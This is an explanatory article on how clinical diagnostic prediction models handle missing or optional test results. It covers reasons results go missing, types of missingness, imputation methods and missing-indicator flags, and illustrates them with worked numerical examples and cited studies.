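# Missing and Optional Test Results in Diagnostic Prediction Models

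## What a model does when a test result is missing

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that combines facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and laboratory results, into a probability. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that the patient has a disease now. ADNEX, for example, estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. A prognostic model estimates the chance that the patient will develop a disease, or suffer some other event, later. QRISK, built for the UK population, estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to test further, refer or treat.

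Diagnostic prediction models often have to work with incomplete information, and many treat some test results as optional. When a result is missing, the software can fill in an estimated value, treat the absence as information about the patient, switch to a model that does not need the result, or give no prediction.

### From test results to a probability

Many clinical models are logistic regressions, the form that Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods across the Stages of Producing Clinical Prediction Models*, use throughout. The model multiplies each input x by a weight φ, adds the products to a constant φ₀, and squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1:

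risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(φ₀ + φ₁x₁ + φ₂x₂ + … )))

Developers estimate the weights from patients whose outcomes they already know.

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) gives the weights of a prognostic model for nausea and vomiting after surgery. The model starts with a constant of 0.12 and subtracts 0.017 for each year of age, 0.50 for current smokers and 1.16 for outpatients. It adds 0.36 for women, 0.60 for a history of motion sickness or of nausea after an operation, 0.48 for abdominal or middle-ear surgery, and 0.35 for an inhaled anaesthetic. For a 40-year-old non-smoking woman with such a history who stays in hospital for abdominal surgery under an inhaled anaesthetic, the sum is 1.23 and the predicted risk is 77%.

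Suppose nobody recorded her history of motion sickness or nausea after surgery. The formula can't be computed as written, because one term has no value. Dropping that term gives 65%, the same figure as for a woman who has definitely never had either, because leaving a term out of a sum is the same as entering zero. Zero means "no" for a yes-or-no question, but it is an impossible blood pressure for a living patient.

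### Why results are missing

A test result is often missing because nobody ordered the test, usually for a reason, and depending on that reason the missing value can suggest either health or disease. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Overmars, Niemantsverdriet and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of considerations behind the laboratory data of a Dutch university hospital. A doctor who sees no fever does not order C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, so a missing value would most likely have been normal. When a patient has the rash of shingles, the diagnosis is already obvious and the doctor does not order antibodies against the virus, though the result would most likely have been abnormal.

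Some test results are missing for reasons that have more to do with the hospital than with the patient. The Japanese study *Characteristics of hospital differences in missing of clinical laboratory test results* (2021) compared two hospitals with different patterns of missing liver tests. One hospital's ordering system often bundled the enzyme ALP with two other liver enzymes, and the other hospital's did not. Which enzyme results were missing may have depended on how the ordering system grouped the tests.

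Even when a doctor orders a test, the result may be pending when the model runs, or it may never arrive. *Therapeutic turnaround times for common laboratory tests in a tertiary hospital in Kenya* tracked 418 blood tests in 2018 and found that 62 results never reached the team that ordered them. Staff misplaced order forms, samples clotted, printed reports went missing, and one patient refused to give a sample.

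Other results exist but are held in a different system. When patients attend several health systems, each system's records have gaps, as *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* (2018) points out. In American insurance data, *Supplementing claims data with outpatient laboratory test results to improve confounding adjustment* (2012) distinguishes tests that were never done from results that a laboratory holds but never sent to the insurer because the two had no data-exchange agreement. Home tests also leave gaps, because most home devices are not linked to the laboratory's computers.

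Finally, the person entering the data may not know a result, or may withhold it. A patient may remember that a cholesterol test was "fine" but not the number. *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2025) includes patients who decline to state their race among its examples of missing data.

### Web calculators, hospital records and chat assistants

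How much a developer can learn about why a value is missing depends on where the tool runs. On the public QRISK page, the instruction "Leave blank if unknown" applies to the cholesterol ratio, blood pressure, blood-pressure variability, height and weight. The user enters all the data, and the calculator receives no reason for a blank field.

How a calculator treats that empty box can change the score. Primary Care IT's *QRISK3 Calculation in EMIS*, a help page for general practices, describes a template with two buttons that calculate a score using the same version of the model. One button sets blood-pressure variability to 0, which is what people commonly do on the website by leaving the box empty. The other uses an estimate of the variability and always gives a higher score.

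A hospital record system may calculate a patient's risk automatically, without anyone typing in the values. During each operation, the system in the study by Kappen and colleagues calculated the patient's risk of nausea. The patient was under anaesthesia by then, so the doctor could no longer ask about smoking or motion sickness. The type of surgery was also commonly missing because the record held it only as free text, so the team had the software estimate it from the surgical department responsible. Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model due to missing risk factors*, count information missing at the moment of calculation among the reasons why hospitals underuse prediction models.

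Unlike a web form, a hospital record contains orders and time stamps, which can help a developer separate a pending result from a test that nobody requested. But it seldom contains the doctor's reasons. Overmars and colleagues note that laboratory order forms usually leave out the clinical question, whereas requests for scans include it.

A user of a chat assistant describes some symptoms, pastes in whatever results are at hand and asks what they might mean. Unlike a form, the conversation has no empty field to show that a result is missing. A result the user doesn't mention could be normal, pending, forgotten or never measured. The assistant can ask for it, which is an advantage over a fixed form. But if the assistant gives a probability, there may be no published formula behind it and no stated rule for missing inputs that anyone could check.

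### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing values by what makes a value more or less likely to be missing. A value is missing completely at random when its chance of being missing has nothing to do with the patient. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data for Clinical Prediction Models* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result.

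A value is "missing at random" when the chance that it is missing depends only on the recorded data. The name is confusing because the gaps can follow a pattern. For example, staff might skip measuring height more often for patients of a certain weight and sex. If both are recorded and nothing else affects who gets measured, then among patients of the same weight and sex, chance alone determines whose height is missing.

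A value is missing not at random when the chance that it is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the recorded data. Digitale and colleagues give the example of lactate, a blood test common in intensive care, which a clinician does not order because she expects the result to be normal. If her expectations tend to be right, low values are missing more often than high ones, and the rest of the record does not fully explain the difference.

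Routine care probably produces a lot of this last kind. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (2022), a study of general-practice data, argues that missing blood pressure readings are most likely missing not at random. Clinicians generally take a reading for a medical reason, so the gaps are unlikely to be pure chance. The record is also unlikely to explain them, because it would have to capture all of the clinician's motives, which draw on many biological, psychological and social factors. The argument is persuasive, but confirming it would require the missing values.

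These gaps come from selective measurement, which means ordering a test because of something about the patient. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its effect with two patients. One has a single blood-pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest. The other stays in the normal range throughout and has no reading. Anyone who averaged the recorded values would conclude that blood pressure in this population is high.

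### Building, checking and using a model

Test results can be missing at three stages. In development, researchers choose the model's inputs and fit its weights. In validation, they test the finished model on data they did not use to fit it. Deployment means using the model on new patients.

Validation has to measure at least two properties of a model, and *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains both using ADNEX. Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients by risk. It is measured by the C-statistic, which is the proportion of all possible pairs of one patient with the disease and one without in which the patient with the disease has the higher predicted risk. For a yes-or-no outcome, the C-statistic equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). A value of 0.5 is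 no better than chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91 in 894 women with an ovarian tumour, which was malignant in 434 of them.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens. Of the patients given a risk of 10%, for example, about one in ten should have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues observe that if someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUC, which measures ranking, would not change, yet doctors following the model would advise even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer against advanced surgery. This matters when results are missing, because a poor rule for handling them can give a whole group of patients the wrong risk while the AUC still looks respectable.

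Some methods that researchers use to handle missing results in a dataset don't work for a new patient. The crudest, deleting every patient with a missing result, doesn't help a doctor who needs a prediction for such a patient. Multiple imputation, the standard method in clinical research, draws several plausible values for each gap, fits the model to each completed copy of the data, and combines the results. Mi and colleagues explain that, to avoid bias, the draws have to take account of the outcome, meaning whether the patient turned out to have the disease, which the doctor doesn't yet know for a new patient.

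One workaround is for the software to add the new patient to the original development data, impute the unknown outcome along with the missing inputs, and refit everything. Mi and colleagues object that this takes heavy computation and requires whoever runs the tool to store the original patients' data securely, which is difficult for a web-based tool.

In *missForestPredict*, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) require any step that prepares data for a prediction to work on a single new patient and without the outcome. The popular package missForest fails the first requirement because it can fill gaps in an existing dataset but not in the data of a patient who arrives later. Albu and colleagues' version saves its fitted imputation models so that software can apply them to new patients.

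The amount of missing data can also change from stage to stage. Developers may fit a model on a research cohort with carefully collected data, and a hospital may then run it on records filled in by busy staff. According to Tsvetanova and colleagues, validation studies frequently handle missing data differently from development studies, and both can differ from what happens in deployment. The published accuracy may therefore have been measured using a method of handling missing data that is never used in patient care.

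### Two different risks for the same patient

Even with perfect data and unlimited computing power, a developer would still have to decide which probability to show when a test result is missing. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) illustrates this choice with a patient who may have a severe brain injury. The model's only input is whether the patient takes anticoagulants (drugs that slow blood clotting). Doctors learn this by asking, and a patient with a serious brain injury may be unable to answer. A blank medication field therefore indicates a higher probability of brain injury, whatever drugs the patient takes.

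One option is to ignore the silence and use only the values on record. With the medication unknown, the estimate is then simply the frequency of brain injury among all such patients. Catoire and colleagues call this the missingness-unconditional risk. The alternative is to use the silence as well, and to estimate the frequency of brain injury among patients who could not report their medication. That is the missingness-conditional risk, and here it is higher. If Y stands for the disease, X_obs for the observed values and M for the missingness pattern (the list of which inputs are present and which are absent), the definitions are:

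missingness-unconditional risk = Pr(Y | X_obs)

missingness-conditional risk = Pr(Y | X_obs, M)

The distinction applies to complete patients too. Someone who can list their medication is awake and talking, which is itself a good sign.

The effect can be large. Catoire and colleagues studied 678 people admitted to a Bordeaux trauma centre after high-speed accidents, of whom 147 had severe injuries. At least one of four inputs was missing for 254 patients (37.5%). One input recorded whether the patient needed oxygen to keep blood saturation up. Of the 121 patients for whom it was blank, 48 (40%) had severe injuries, compared with 99 (18%) of the 557 for whom staff had filled it in.

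In these records, a missing oxygen measurement was a warning sign. This is surprising because the paper suggests that staff may skip the measurement when a patient looks stable, which would make a missing value reassuring. Perhaps staff were too busy with the worst cases to write the reading down, though the figures alone cannot show that. A plausible explanation for a missing result still has to be checked against the data.

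The two risks are equal when, among patients with the same recorded values, whether the other results are missing is unrelated to the disease. When the risks differ, a model's estimate can match only one of them, and its documentation may not make clear which. The QRISK page describes its score as "the average risk of people with the same risk factors as those entered". Read literally, that is a missingness-unconditional risk, but few people who leave the cholesterol box empty will have considered the distinction.

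### A thousand patients and one blank field

To illustrate the choice, suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients who might have a certain disease. The model's only input is one test. Doctors order it for 400 patients, mostly those they are worried about, and do not record why. Every patient's true diagnosis eventually becomes known.

| Group | Test result | Patients | Diseased | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
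| Tested | Positive | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Tested | Negative | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| All tested | | 400 | 104 | 26% |
| Untested | Would have been positive | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Untested | Would have been negative | 550 | 11 | 2% |
| All untested | | 600 | 36 | 6% |
| Everyone | | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

Suppose each untested patient is counted by the result they would have had. The result then predicts disease equally well in tested and untested patients: in both groups, half of those with a positive result have the disease, compared with 2% of those with a negative result. But doctors tested 200 of the 250 patients with a positive result and only 200 of the 750 with a negative one. Nothing else on record explains this difference, so the results are missing not at random.

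A developer would see only part of the table. The data would include the 400 results and the 36 cases of disease among the 600 untested patients, but not how those 600 divide into 50 and 550.

Another patient now arrives, and the field for the test result is blank. What risk should the model show? The table offers four candidates:

- 2%, the share diseased among patients with a negative result
- 6%, the share among untested patients
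- 14%, the share among everyone
- 26%, the share among tested patients

By the definitions above, 14% is the missingness-unconditional risk, and 6% is the missingness-conditional risk for a patient whose blank arose in the same way as the other 600. The choice of estimate can determine whether the patient is referred. Doctors often use a 10% threshold when acting on an ADNEX estimate. A clinic with the same threshold for this disease would refer the patient at 14% or 26% and send the patient home at 2% or 6%.

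## First view: fill in the missing result

The most direct way to calculate a risk for the patient with the blank field is to fill it in, which is called imputation. Once the software has imputed a value, the formula runs as if the doctor had ordered the test.

Much of the case for imputation is practical. A model with ten optional inputs can meet 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of missing results. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) point out in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* that each pattern is in principle a separate prediction problem. Imputation lets one formula with one set of weights handle them all. Researchers have a single model to publish and update, every patient gets an estimate, and a doctor who can see the filled-in value can correct it. Imputation also works with a previously published formula, without refitting it.

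A less obvious argument is that the weights describe how a test result relates to disease, and that relation may hold even after a hospital changes how it orders tests. Albu and colleagues suggest that developers may do better with an imputer that closely estimates patients' true values if the way staff record data is likely to change but those values are not.

### Four ways to choose a value

The simplest rule assumes that the missing result would have been normal. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* describes a version that uses the midpoint of the normal range. In that study, the normal range for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, is 7 to 20, so the software enters 13.5. The deployed tool stores one number per test, and a developer can choose it without any patient data. But the rule works only when clinicians skip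 a test because they presume the result would be normal. It suits a patient whose C-reactive protein was not measured because they had no fever, but it is wrong for a patient who had no antibody test because their shingles rash was obvious.

A developer can instead enter the mean of the recorded results, or the median, which a few extreme results barely affect. For a yes-or-no input, the mean is the proportion of patients with a "yes". For the woman whose history of motion sickness or nausea nobody recorded, the nausea model gives 77% if she has such a history and 65% if she doesn't. If 30% of patients have one, the software enters 0.3, adds 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18 to the sum, and gets 69%. The tool again stores one number per input, or a few if the developer wants separate values for men and women. But a 35-year-old and a 75-year-old with no blood-pressure reading get the same blood pressure.

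A better guess uses the patient's other inputs. If all the inputs together follow a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve extended to several variables at once), the expected value of the missing ones is:

x̂_mis = μ_mis + Σ_mis,obs Σ_obs,obs⁻¹ (x_obs − μ_obs)

Here μ_mis and μ_obs are the averages of the missing and observed inputs. Σ_obs,obs contains the variances and covariances of the observed inputs, and Σ_mis,obs contains the covariances between the missing inputs and the observed ones. The formula starts from the average and moves away from it according to how unusual the patient's other values are. With one missing and one observed input it shrinks to:

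x̂₁ = μ₁ + ρ (σ₁/σ₂)(x₂ − μ₂)

where ρ is the correlation and the σs are standard deviations. Suppose that blood pressure averages 130 with a standard deviation of 20, age averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.4. A 70-year-old with no reading then gets 130 + 0.4 × 2 × 20 = 146. For a model with ten inputs, the tool has to store ten means and 55 variances and covariances, and those 65 numbers cover every missingness pattern.

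More flexible imputers need more storage. The missForestPredict package starts from the mean, then predicts each input from the others with a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and repeats the cycle until the error stops falling. The tool must keep every forest from every cycle. For a dataset of 49,679 hospital admissions of people with diabetes, Albu and colleagues' stored imputer took up 3.4 gigabytes, though limiting the trees to ten levels cut that to 241 megabytes. K-nearest neighbours, another popular method, copies values from the most similar earlier patients. It has no model to store, but it needs the full training data every time it runs, which is awkward when the data are medical records.

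All these rules enter a single value and so hide its uncertainty. The remaining option is multiple imputation, which draws several values for the new patient's missing result, calculates the risk with each, and averages the risks. The tool then has to store the spread of the missing value as well as its expected level. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival for hospitalized COVID-19 patients* uses five draws per missing value and proposes giving the doctor the range of risks along with the average. Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models*, recommend drawing several values at the point of use and found this particularly useful when a patient lacks more than one input. Their 95% intervals contained the target value 95% of the time, as they should.

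An interval that accurately reflects uncertainty can still be unhelpful. *The use of imputation in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports a study in which 17 clinicians were shown a cardiovascular risk tool that filled in missing values. They found the filled-in values reasonable, but were uncomfortable with the resulting risks and judged the intervals too wide for reliable decisions.

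### Keeping the diagnosis out of the imputer

A developer could use the diagnosis to fill in missing results in the development data, even though the diagnosis is unknown when the tool runs. Doing so can harm the tool's predictions.

Suppose the developer in the thousand-patient example lets the imputer use the diagnosis to fill in each untested patient's most likely result. Among tested patients, 100 of the 104 with the disease were positive, and 196 of the 296 without it were negative. The imputer therefore gives all 36 diseased untested patients a positive result and all 564 healthy ones a negative result. In the completed data, the test appears to separate these two groups perfectly. A model trained on these data gives a risk of 58% after a positive result (136 of 236) and 0.5% after a negative one (4 of 764). The correct figures are 50% and 2%.

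Albu and colleagues avoid this by leaving the outcome out of the imputer from the start. The COVID-19 researchers included it during development because they were filling gaps with random draws, which do not exaggerate the link between test and disease as most-likely values do. Their imputer could then fill gaps for new patients whose outcome was still unknown. The study protocol *Diabetes after pregnancy* also includes the outcome when filling gaps in the development data, and notes that the deployed tool will have to work without it. The imputer used for new patients therefore differs slightly from the one used to develop the model.

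### Adding an imputer to a finished model

Now suppose a research team has fitted the model to the 400 tested patients and published it. The model predicts a 50% probability of disease after a positive result and 2% after a negative one. A hospital wants to use it for all patients, so it adds an imputer to fill in missing results.

If the hospital assumes that a missing result is negative, an untested patient gets 2%. If it draws plausible results from the tested patients, half of whom were positive, the average risk is:

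0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 2% = 26%

The disease is present in 6% of untested patients. One rule for filling in the missing result gives a third of that figure and the other gives more than four times that figure, even though the published model is exactly right for patients whose result is known.

What the imputer needs is the share of untested patients who would have tested positive. That is 50 of 600, or 8.3%, and with it the calculation gives 0.083 × 50% + 0.917 × 2% = 6%. But no developer can see that figure, and the tested patients are a poor guide to it because doctors did not choose them by chance. (The general proof belongs with the question of whether the reason for a missing test stays the same.)

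Even a correct estimate of the missing result can give the wrong risk if the software enters it as a single number, because a logistic formula is curved and the risk at the average input is not the average of the risks. Entering 0.5 for the missing test, halfway between negative and positive, gives a risk of 12.5%, but the average of the risks for the two results is 26%. Entering the correct value of 0.083 gives 2.7% instead of 6%. For continuous inputs, Le Morvan and colleagues prove more generally that filling in the best possible value and then applying the best possible model for complete data does not usually give the best possible prediction. The loss is small if the risk changes almost in a straight line over the plausible values, or if the other inputs predict the missing value closely. Averaging the predicted risks over several draws of the missing value removes the error due to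 curvature, but it doesn't correct for draws from the wrong group of patients.

### Training the model on filled-in data

The developer can instead fill in the missing results first and then train the model on all 1,000 patients. Le Morvan and colleagues proved that almost any fill-in rule, even filling in a constant, then leads to the best possible predictions, provided that the model is flexible enough and has unlimited data. The theorem holds even when results are missing not at random.

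The filled-in value does not have to be a good estimate of the missing result, because a flexible model can use it as a marker that the result is missing. For example, three continuous laboratory results can be treated as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Patients with complete results are scattered through that space. If one result is missing and the software calculates it from the other two, every patient missing that result lands on a single surface, where patients with complete results almost never fall. A flexible model can therefore learn separate risks for points on the surface from the patients who lacked that result. Surfaces for different missingness patterns may cross, but for almost all fill-in rules the crossings are too small to matter.

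The theorem assumes continuous inputs, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no tests, for which the choice of value does matter. Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021) show in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* that the software has to enter a value that no tested patient has. If the developer in the example fills every blank with "negative", the 600 untested patients join the 200 who tested negative. The combined group contains 40 cases among 800 patients, so the retrained model gives all of them a 5% risk. That is slightly too low for the untested patients and more than double the correct 2% for those who tested negative. If the developer enters a third value, such as "not done", the untested patients stay separate and the model gives them the correct risk of 6% (36 out of 600).

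The predictions also depend on how flexible the model is. Suppose the developer enters 0.5 for every missing result and refits a logistic regression with a single weight for the test. Negative, missing and positive results must then be equally spaced on the log-odds scale, which doesn't match the data. The best fit gives untested patients a risk of about 7%, but it gives patients with a negative result 0.6% instead of 2%. A decision tree can give each of the three values its own risk, so it would get all three right.

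The same blank field can produce a risk of 26% or 6%, depending on whether the fill-in rule is added after the model is trained or used during training. A finished model uses a filled-in value as if it were a laboratory measurement, so any error in the value passes into the risk. A model trained on filled-in data has been fitted to the fill-in rule, including its quirks, so a hospital cannot safely replace the rule, even with a more accurate one. If the model was trained to give 6% for "not done" and the hospital's software sends "negative" instead, the patient's predicted risk is 2%. The 6% is also a missingness-conditional risk, so it stays correct only while doctors keep choosing whom to test in the same way.

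The theorem does not specify how much data a model needs. Le Morvan and colleagues show that the ideal rule for filled-in data can contain sudden jumps, which are hard to learn from a limited number of patients. They therefore recommend training the imputer and the model together, so that each adapts to the other. In simulations with 50 inputs, half the values deleted and 100,000 training cases, a neural network trained this way outperformed every practical method they tried that filled in the gaps before training the model.

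Bertsimas and colleagues compared replacing missing categorical values with the most common category and giving them a category of their own. Using the most common category clearly reduced accuracy with simulated outcomes, but they found no significant difference with the real outcomes, which were available for 35 datasets. The advantage that the theory predicts may require more data, or a more flexible model, than many developers have.

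### How much a better guess is worth

If a trained model can compensate for a crude imputed value, sophisticated imputation should bring only small gains. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) measured these gains in *Imputation for prediction*. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 datasets at random and filled the gaps with four methods, ranging from the mean to random forests. They then trained three kinds of model on the completed data, using the same imputer in training and testing. The experiment took about a million runs, including tuning and repetition.

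They scored both the filled-in values and the final predictions by R², the share of variation that an estimate explains. Raising the imputation R² by 0.1 typically raised the prediction R² by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, a method based on decision trees and the strongest of the three, the gain was about a quarter of that. Replacing the mean with an imputer whose R² is 0.3 higher would therefore raise XGBoost's prediction R² by only about 0.0075.

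Purely random gaps are the easiest to fill, so Le Morvan and Varoquaux regard these figures as close to an upper limit. When they made the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, the benefit shrank further. For two of the three models, better imputation made predictions slightly worse on average, mainly because filling gaps with the mean worked well. It probably did so because it left a recognisable trace of which values were missing. The datasets were general benchmarks with numerical outcomes, not diagnostic records.

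Albu and colleagues' comparison is closer to medicine and shows when the choice of imputer matters. They tested missForestPredict against other imputers in 48 simulated scenarios and on eight large public datasets, most of them medical, and trained four types of prediction model after each imputation. Their main measure for yes-or-no outcomes was the Brier skill score, which is 0 for a model no better than giving everyone the average risk and 1 for a perfect model.

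When the inputs were only weakly correlated (0.1), no imputer noticeably beat the mean, and several did worse because they fitted noise. In one comparison, XGBoost scored 0.099 after mean imputation and 0.082 after a multiple-imputation method based on random forests. When the correlation was strong (0.7), the mean did worse than other imputers, especially for regression models. One regression scored 0.117 with the mean and 0.137 with missForestPredict. This fits the theory that regression models are less able to compensate for a crude value and that strongly correlated inputs help the imputer estimate the missing one. On the four datasets with naturally occurring gaps, the mean (or the most common category) was again among the best methods, along with missForestPredict and a simpler tree-based imputer.

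Albu and colleagues found that deleting values improved a random forest's predictions when the simulated gaps depended on the outcome. The forest scored 0.188 when trained on mean-filled data and 0.148 when trained on the complete data. Their explanation is that the trees could identify patients whose missing values had been filled with the mean and learn their risk, so the gaps supplied information that the measurements did not.

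*R-miss-tastic* (2019), a guide to methods for missing data, recommends filling in missing values with the mean for prediction when data are plentiful, but notes that multiple imputation can do better when data are limited.

### Imputation with published equations

Most hospitals that use a risk equation rely on weights that someone else fitted, so the quality of the filled-in value matters again.

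Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings*, built an imputer for the nausea model from knowledge of their own hospital in Utrecht. It estimated the type of surgery from the surgical department. If the department was missing, it could infer that from the operating room, using more than 50,000 earlier procedures. The team tested the imputer in a group of 3,822 patients, among those whose outcome was known, by treating the type of surgery, smoking and history of nausea or motion sickness as missing for everyone. The C-statistic was 0.67 with the imputer, 0.65 with the overall mean entered or the inputs left out, and 0.68 with the real values, so using local knowledge recovered most of the small loss.

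In *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice* (2021), Nijman's team compared filling in missing values with the mean and with values predicted from a multivariate normal distribution. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme, was 1.01 with the predicted values and 0.92 with the mean. The improvement was greatest when the imputer also used auxiliary variables, which are patient data that the risk model doesn't use. When the team built the imputer on one cohort and applied it to another, calibration worsened but discrimination stayed similar. They advise hospitals to update the imputer for each new setting, so a tool that comes with stored means and covariances needs local maintenance even if its risk equation never changes.

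In *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values*, Berkelmans, Read and colleagues (2022) found more support for simple methods. In cardiovascular models, filling in the median worked about as well as complex alternatives unless the most important input, such as age, was missing. Since clinics nearly always know a patient's age, this finding is reassuring for ranking patients by risk, though a much larger study suggests it is less reassuring for estimating how large that risk is.

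In *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*, Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined PREVENT, a set of American equations for cardiovascular disease risk, in records from the Duke University Health System in North Carolina. One cohort contained 127,151 patients with complete data. The other contained 406,230 patients and allowed missing laboratory results and vital signs, which the researchers filled with the median for the patient's race and sex. Imputation allowed the equations to score about three times as many people.

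Discrimination over five years hardly changed. The C-index, a version of the C-statistic for outcomes that occur over time, was 0.77 for both sexes with complete data. In the larger cohort, which included filled-in values, it was 0.77 for women and 0.75 for men. Calibration was worse in the larger cohort, where the equations underestimated risk more. Refitting the models to local data improved calibration only modestly.

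The study can't show how much of the extra underestimation came from the medians, because the two cohorts contained different people. The average age was 49 in the larger cohort and 53 to 54 in the smaller, and patients with incomplete records may also differ in ways that no equation captures. A cleaner test would delete known values from complete records, but the deletions would have to match the selective way doctors leave tests out. Race-specific medians also bring race back into the PREVENT equations, which exclude it by design, so two patients with identical recorded values can get different risk estimates because of their race.

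AJMC's *PREVENT Equations Show Strong CVD Risk Prediction in EHR Data Despite Missing Information* (2026), a news report on the study, says Hong's team advises health systems to check calibration within subgroups before using the equations, particularly where a fixed risk threshold guides treatment. *The coverage gap in PREVENT*, a 2026 commentary, cites an American guideline that uses a PREVENT score of 7.5% as the threshold for starting certain drugs in some adults with type 2 diabetes. It argues that missing results are plausibly related to the risk the equations estimate, and that standard imputation cannot correct for this. If filled-in values lower the estimate to 7% for a patient whose true risk is 9%, the patient may keep the same place in the ranking but miss the treatment.

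## Second view: treat the missing result as information

Software can treat a missing result as evidence, rather than trying to estimate what the result would have been. In the thousand-patient example, 26% of tested patients had the disease, compared with 6% of untested patients. Someone who knew only whether the doctor had ordered the test could therefore tell a high-risk group from a low-risk one.

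A missing result can be informative because doctors know things that the record leaves out. They notice that a patient is pale or short of breath, hear how the symptoms began, and decide whether a test is worth doing. Hardly any of what they observe is recorded in the fields a model uses, but the presence or absence of a result reflects their decision. A developer who uses that information aims to estimate the missingness-conditional risk.

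One objection applies particularly to diagnostic tools. If the doctor reading the score also decided against the test, the score partly reflects her own judgement, and she may mistake it for independent confirmation. The objection is weaker when somebody else acts on the score, such as a specialist team using it to choose which inpatients to visit.

### What test orders predicted in Boston

The classic evidence comes from *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018), in which Agniel, Kohane and Weber studied 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they examined whether an order for the test, whatever its result, predicted survival three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race. It did for 233 of the tests (86%).

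For 211 of those tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, some of which doctors at the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups, they were more likely to survive. A missing result was therefore usually linked to a lower risk of death but sometimes to a higher one, so a model has to learn which applies to each test.

The timing of an order was informative too. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm, even those with an abnormal count (93.0% for a low count and 91.4% for a high one). Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Early morning tests also come mostly from people already in hospital, which explained some but not all of the difference. Agniel and colleagues compared timing with results for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival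 more accurately for 118 of them.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the value of the test order. Each model contained only one type of test plus age, sex and race, and the order would add less to a model that also had diagnoses and other results. Survival is also easier to predict from an order than a diagnosis is. An order may show that a doctor thinks the patient is generally unwell, which helps to predict death, without showing which disease the doctor suspects. A web calculator also has no time stamps, so it can use only whether a result was left blank.

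### Adding a flag to the formula

The usual way to put a blank into a regression is a missing indicator, or flag: an extra input m that is 1 when the result is absent and 0 when it is present. The developer also sets the result z to a fixed value, usually zero, when it is absent. The sum inside the logistic formula, which is the log-odds of disease, then becomes:

log-odds = a + b·z·(1 − m) + g·m

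Here a is the constant, b is the weight of the result and g is the weight of the flag. For a patient with a result, m is 0 and the formula becomes a + bz; for a patient without one, it becomes a + g. Other inputs, such as age, have their own terms as usual.

In the thousand-patient example, let a positive result be 1 and a negative result 0. The fitted weights follow from the three groups:

- Negative result, 2% risk: a = ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89
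- Positive result, 50% risk: a + b = ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so b = 3.89
- No result, 6% risk: a + g = ln(0.06/0.94) = −2.75, so g = 1.14

The model now gives all three groups the right risk, which the refitted regression with a single weight could not do.

Setting the blank to zero without adding the flag is an error, because the model then gives an untested patient the same log-odds, a, as a patient whose result really was zero. In the example, this is the same as filling in "negative". The error is worse with blood pressure, because fitting the line to a cluster of impossible zeros far from the real readings distorts the weight that the model applies to patients whose pressure is known.

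In ordinary regression, once the formula includes the flag, the fixed value entered for blanks doesn't affect the predictions. If the developer enters some other value c for every blank, the log-odds for an untested patient is a + bc + g′, and the fitted flag weight changes to g′ = g − bc. Entering "positive" for every blank in the example gives g′ = 1.14 − 3.89 = −2.75, and the risk is still 6%. The fixed value does affect predictions under methods that shrink weights towards zero to prevent overfitting, because they penalize a large flag weight more than a small one.

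The weight g includes every average difference between untested patients and otherwise similar patients with a result of zero. Part of that difference comes from the unseen results, because 50 of the 600 untested patients would have tested positive. Part may come from other things the doctor knew, and part may be administrative, such as a laboratory that closes at weekends. The data do not show how much each contributes, but this does not matter for prediction as long as the mixture stays the same.

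The flag for a blank result adds as much to the log-odds as a test result of z = g/b would. In the example, this value is 1.14/3.89 = 0.29, or 29% of the way from negative to positive. It is well above 8.3%, the share of untested patients who would have tested positive, because the logistic formula is curved.

Adding a flag to a regression is therefore the same as filling in one particular constant, chosen to reproduce the observed frequency of disease rather than to match the missing results. If the test has units, a doctor can judge whether that constant makes sense.

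### When one constant is not enough

A single flag weight applies to everyone who lacks the test, but a blank can mean different things for different patients. A missing C-reactive protein is reassuring in a patient without a fever. In a patient with a high fever, it more likely means that the result is still pending. The formula can allow for this with an interaction, a term that applies only when the flag and another input x occur together:

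log-odds = a + b·z·(1 − m) + c·x + g·m + h·m·x

The weight of x is c when the test is present and c + h when it is absent.

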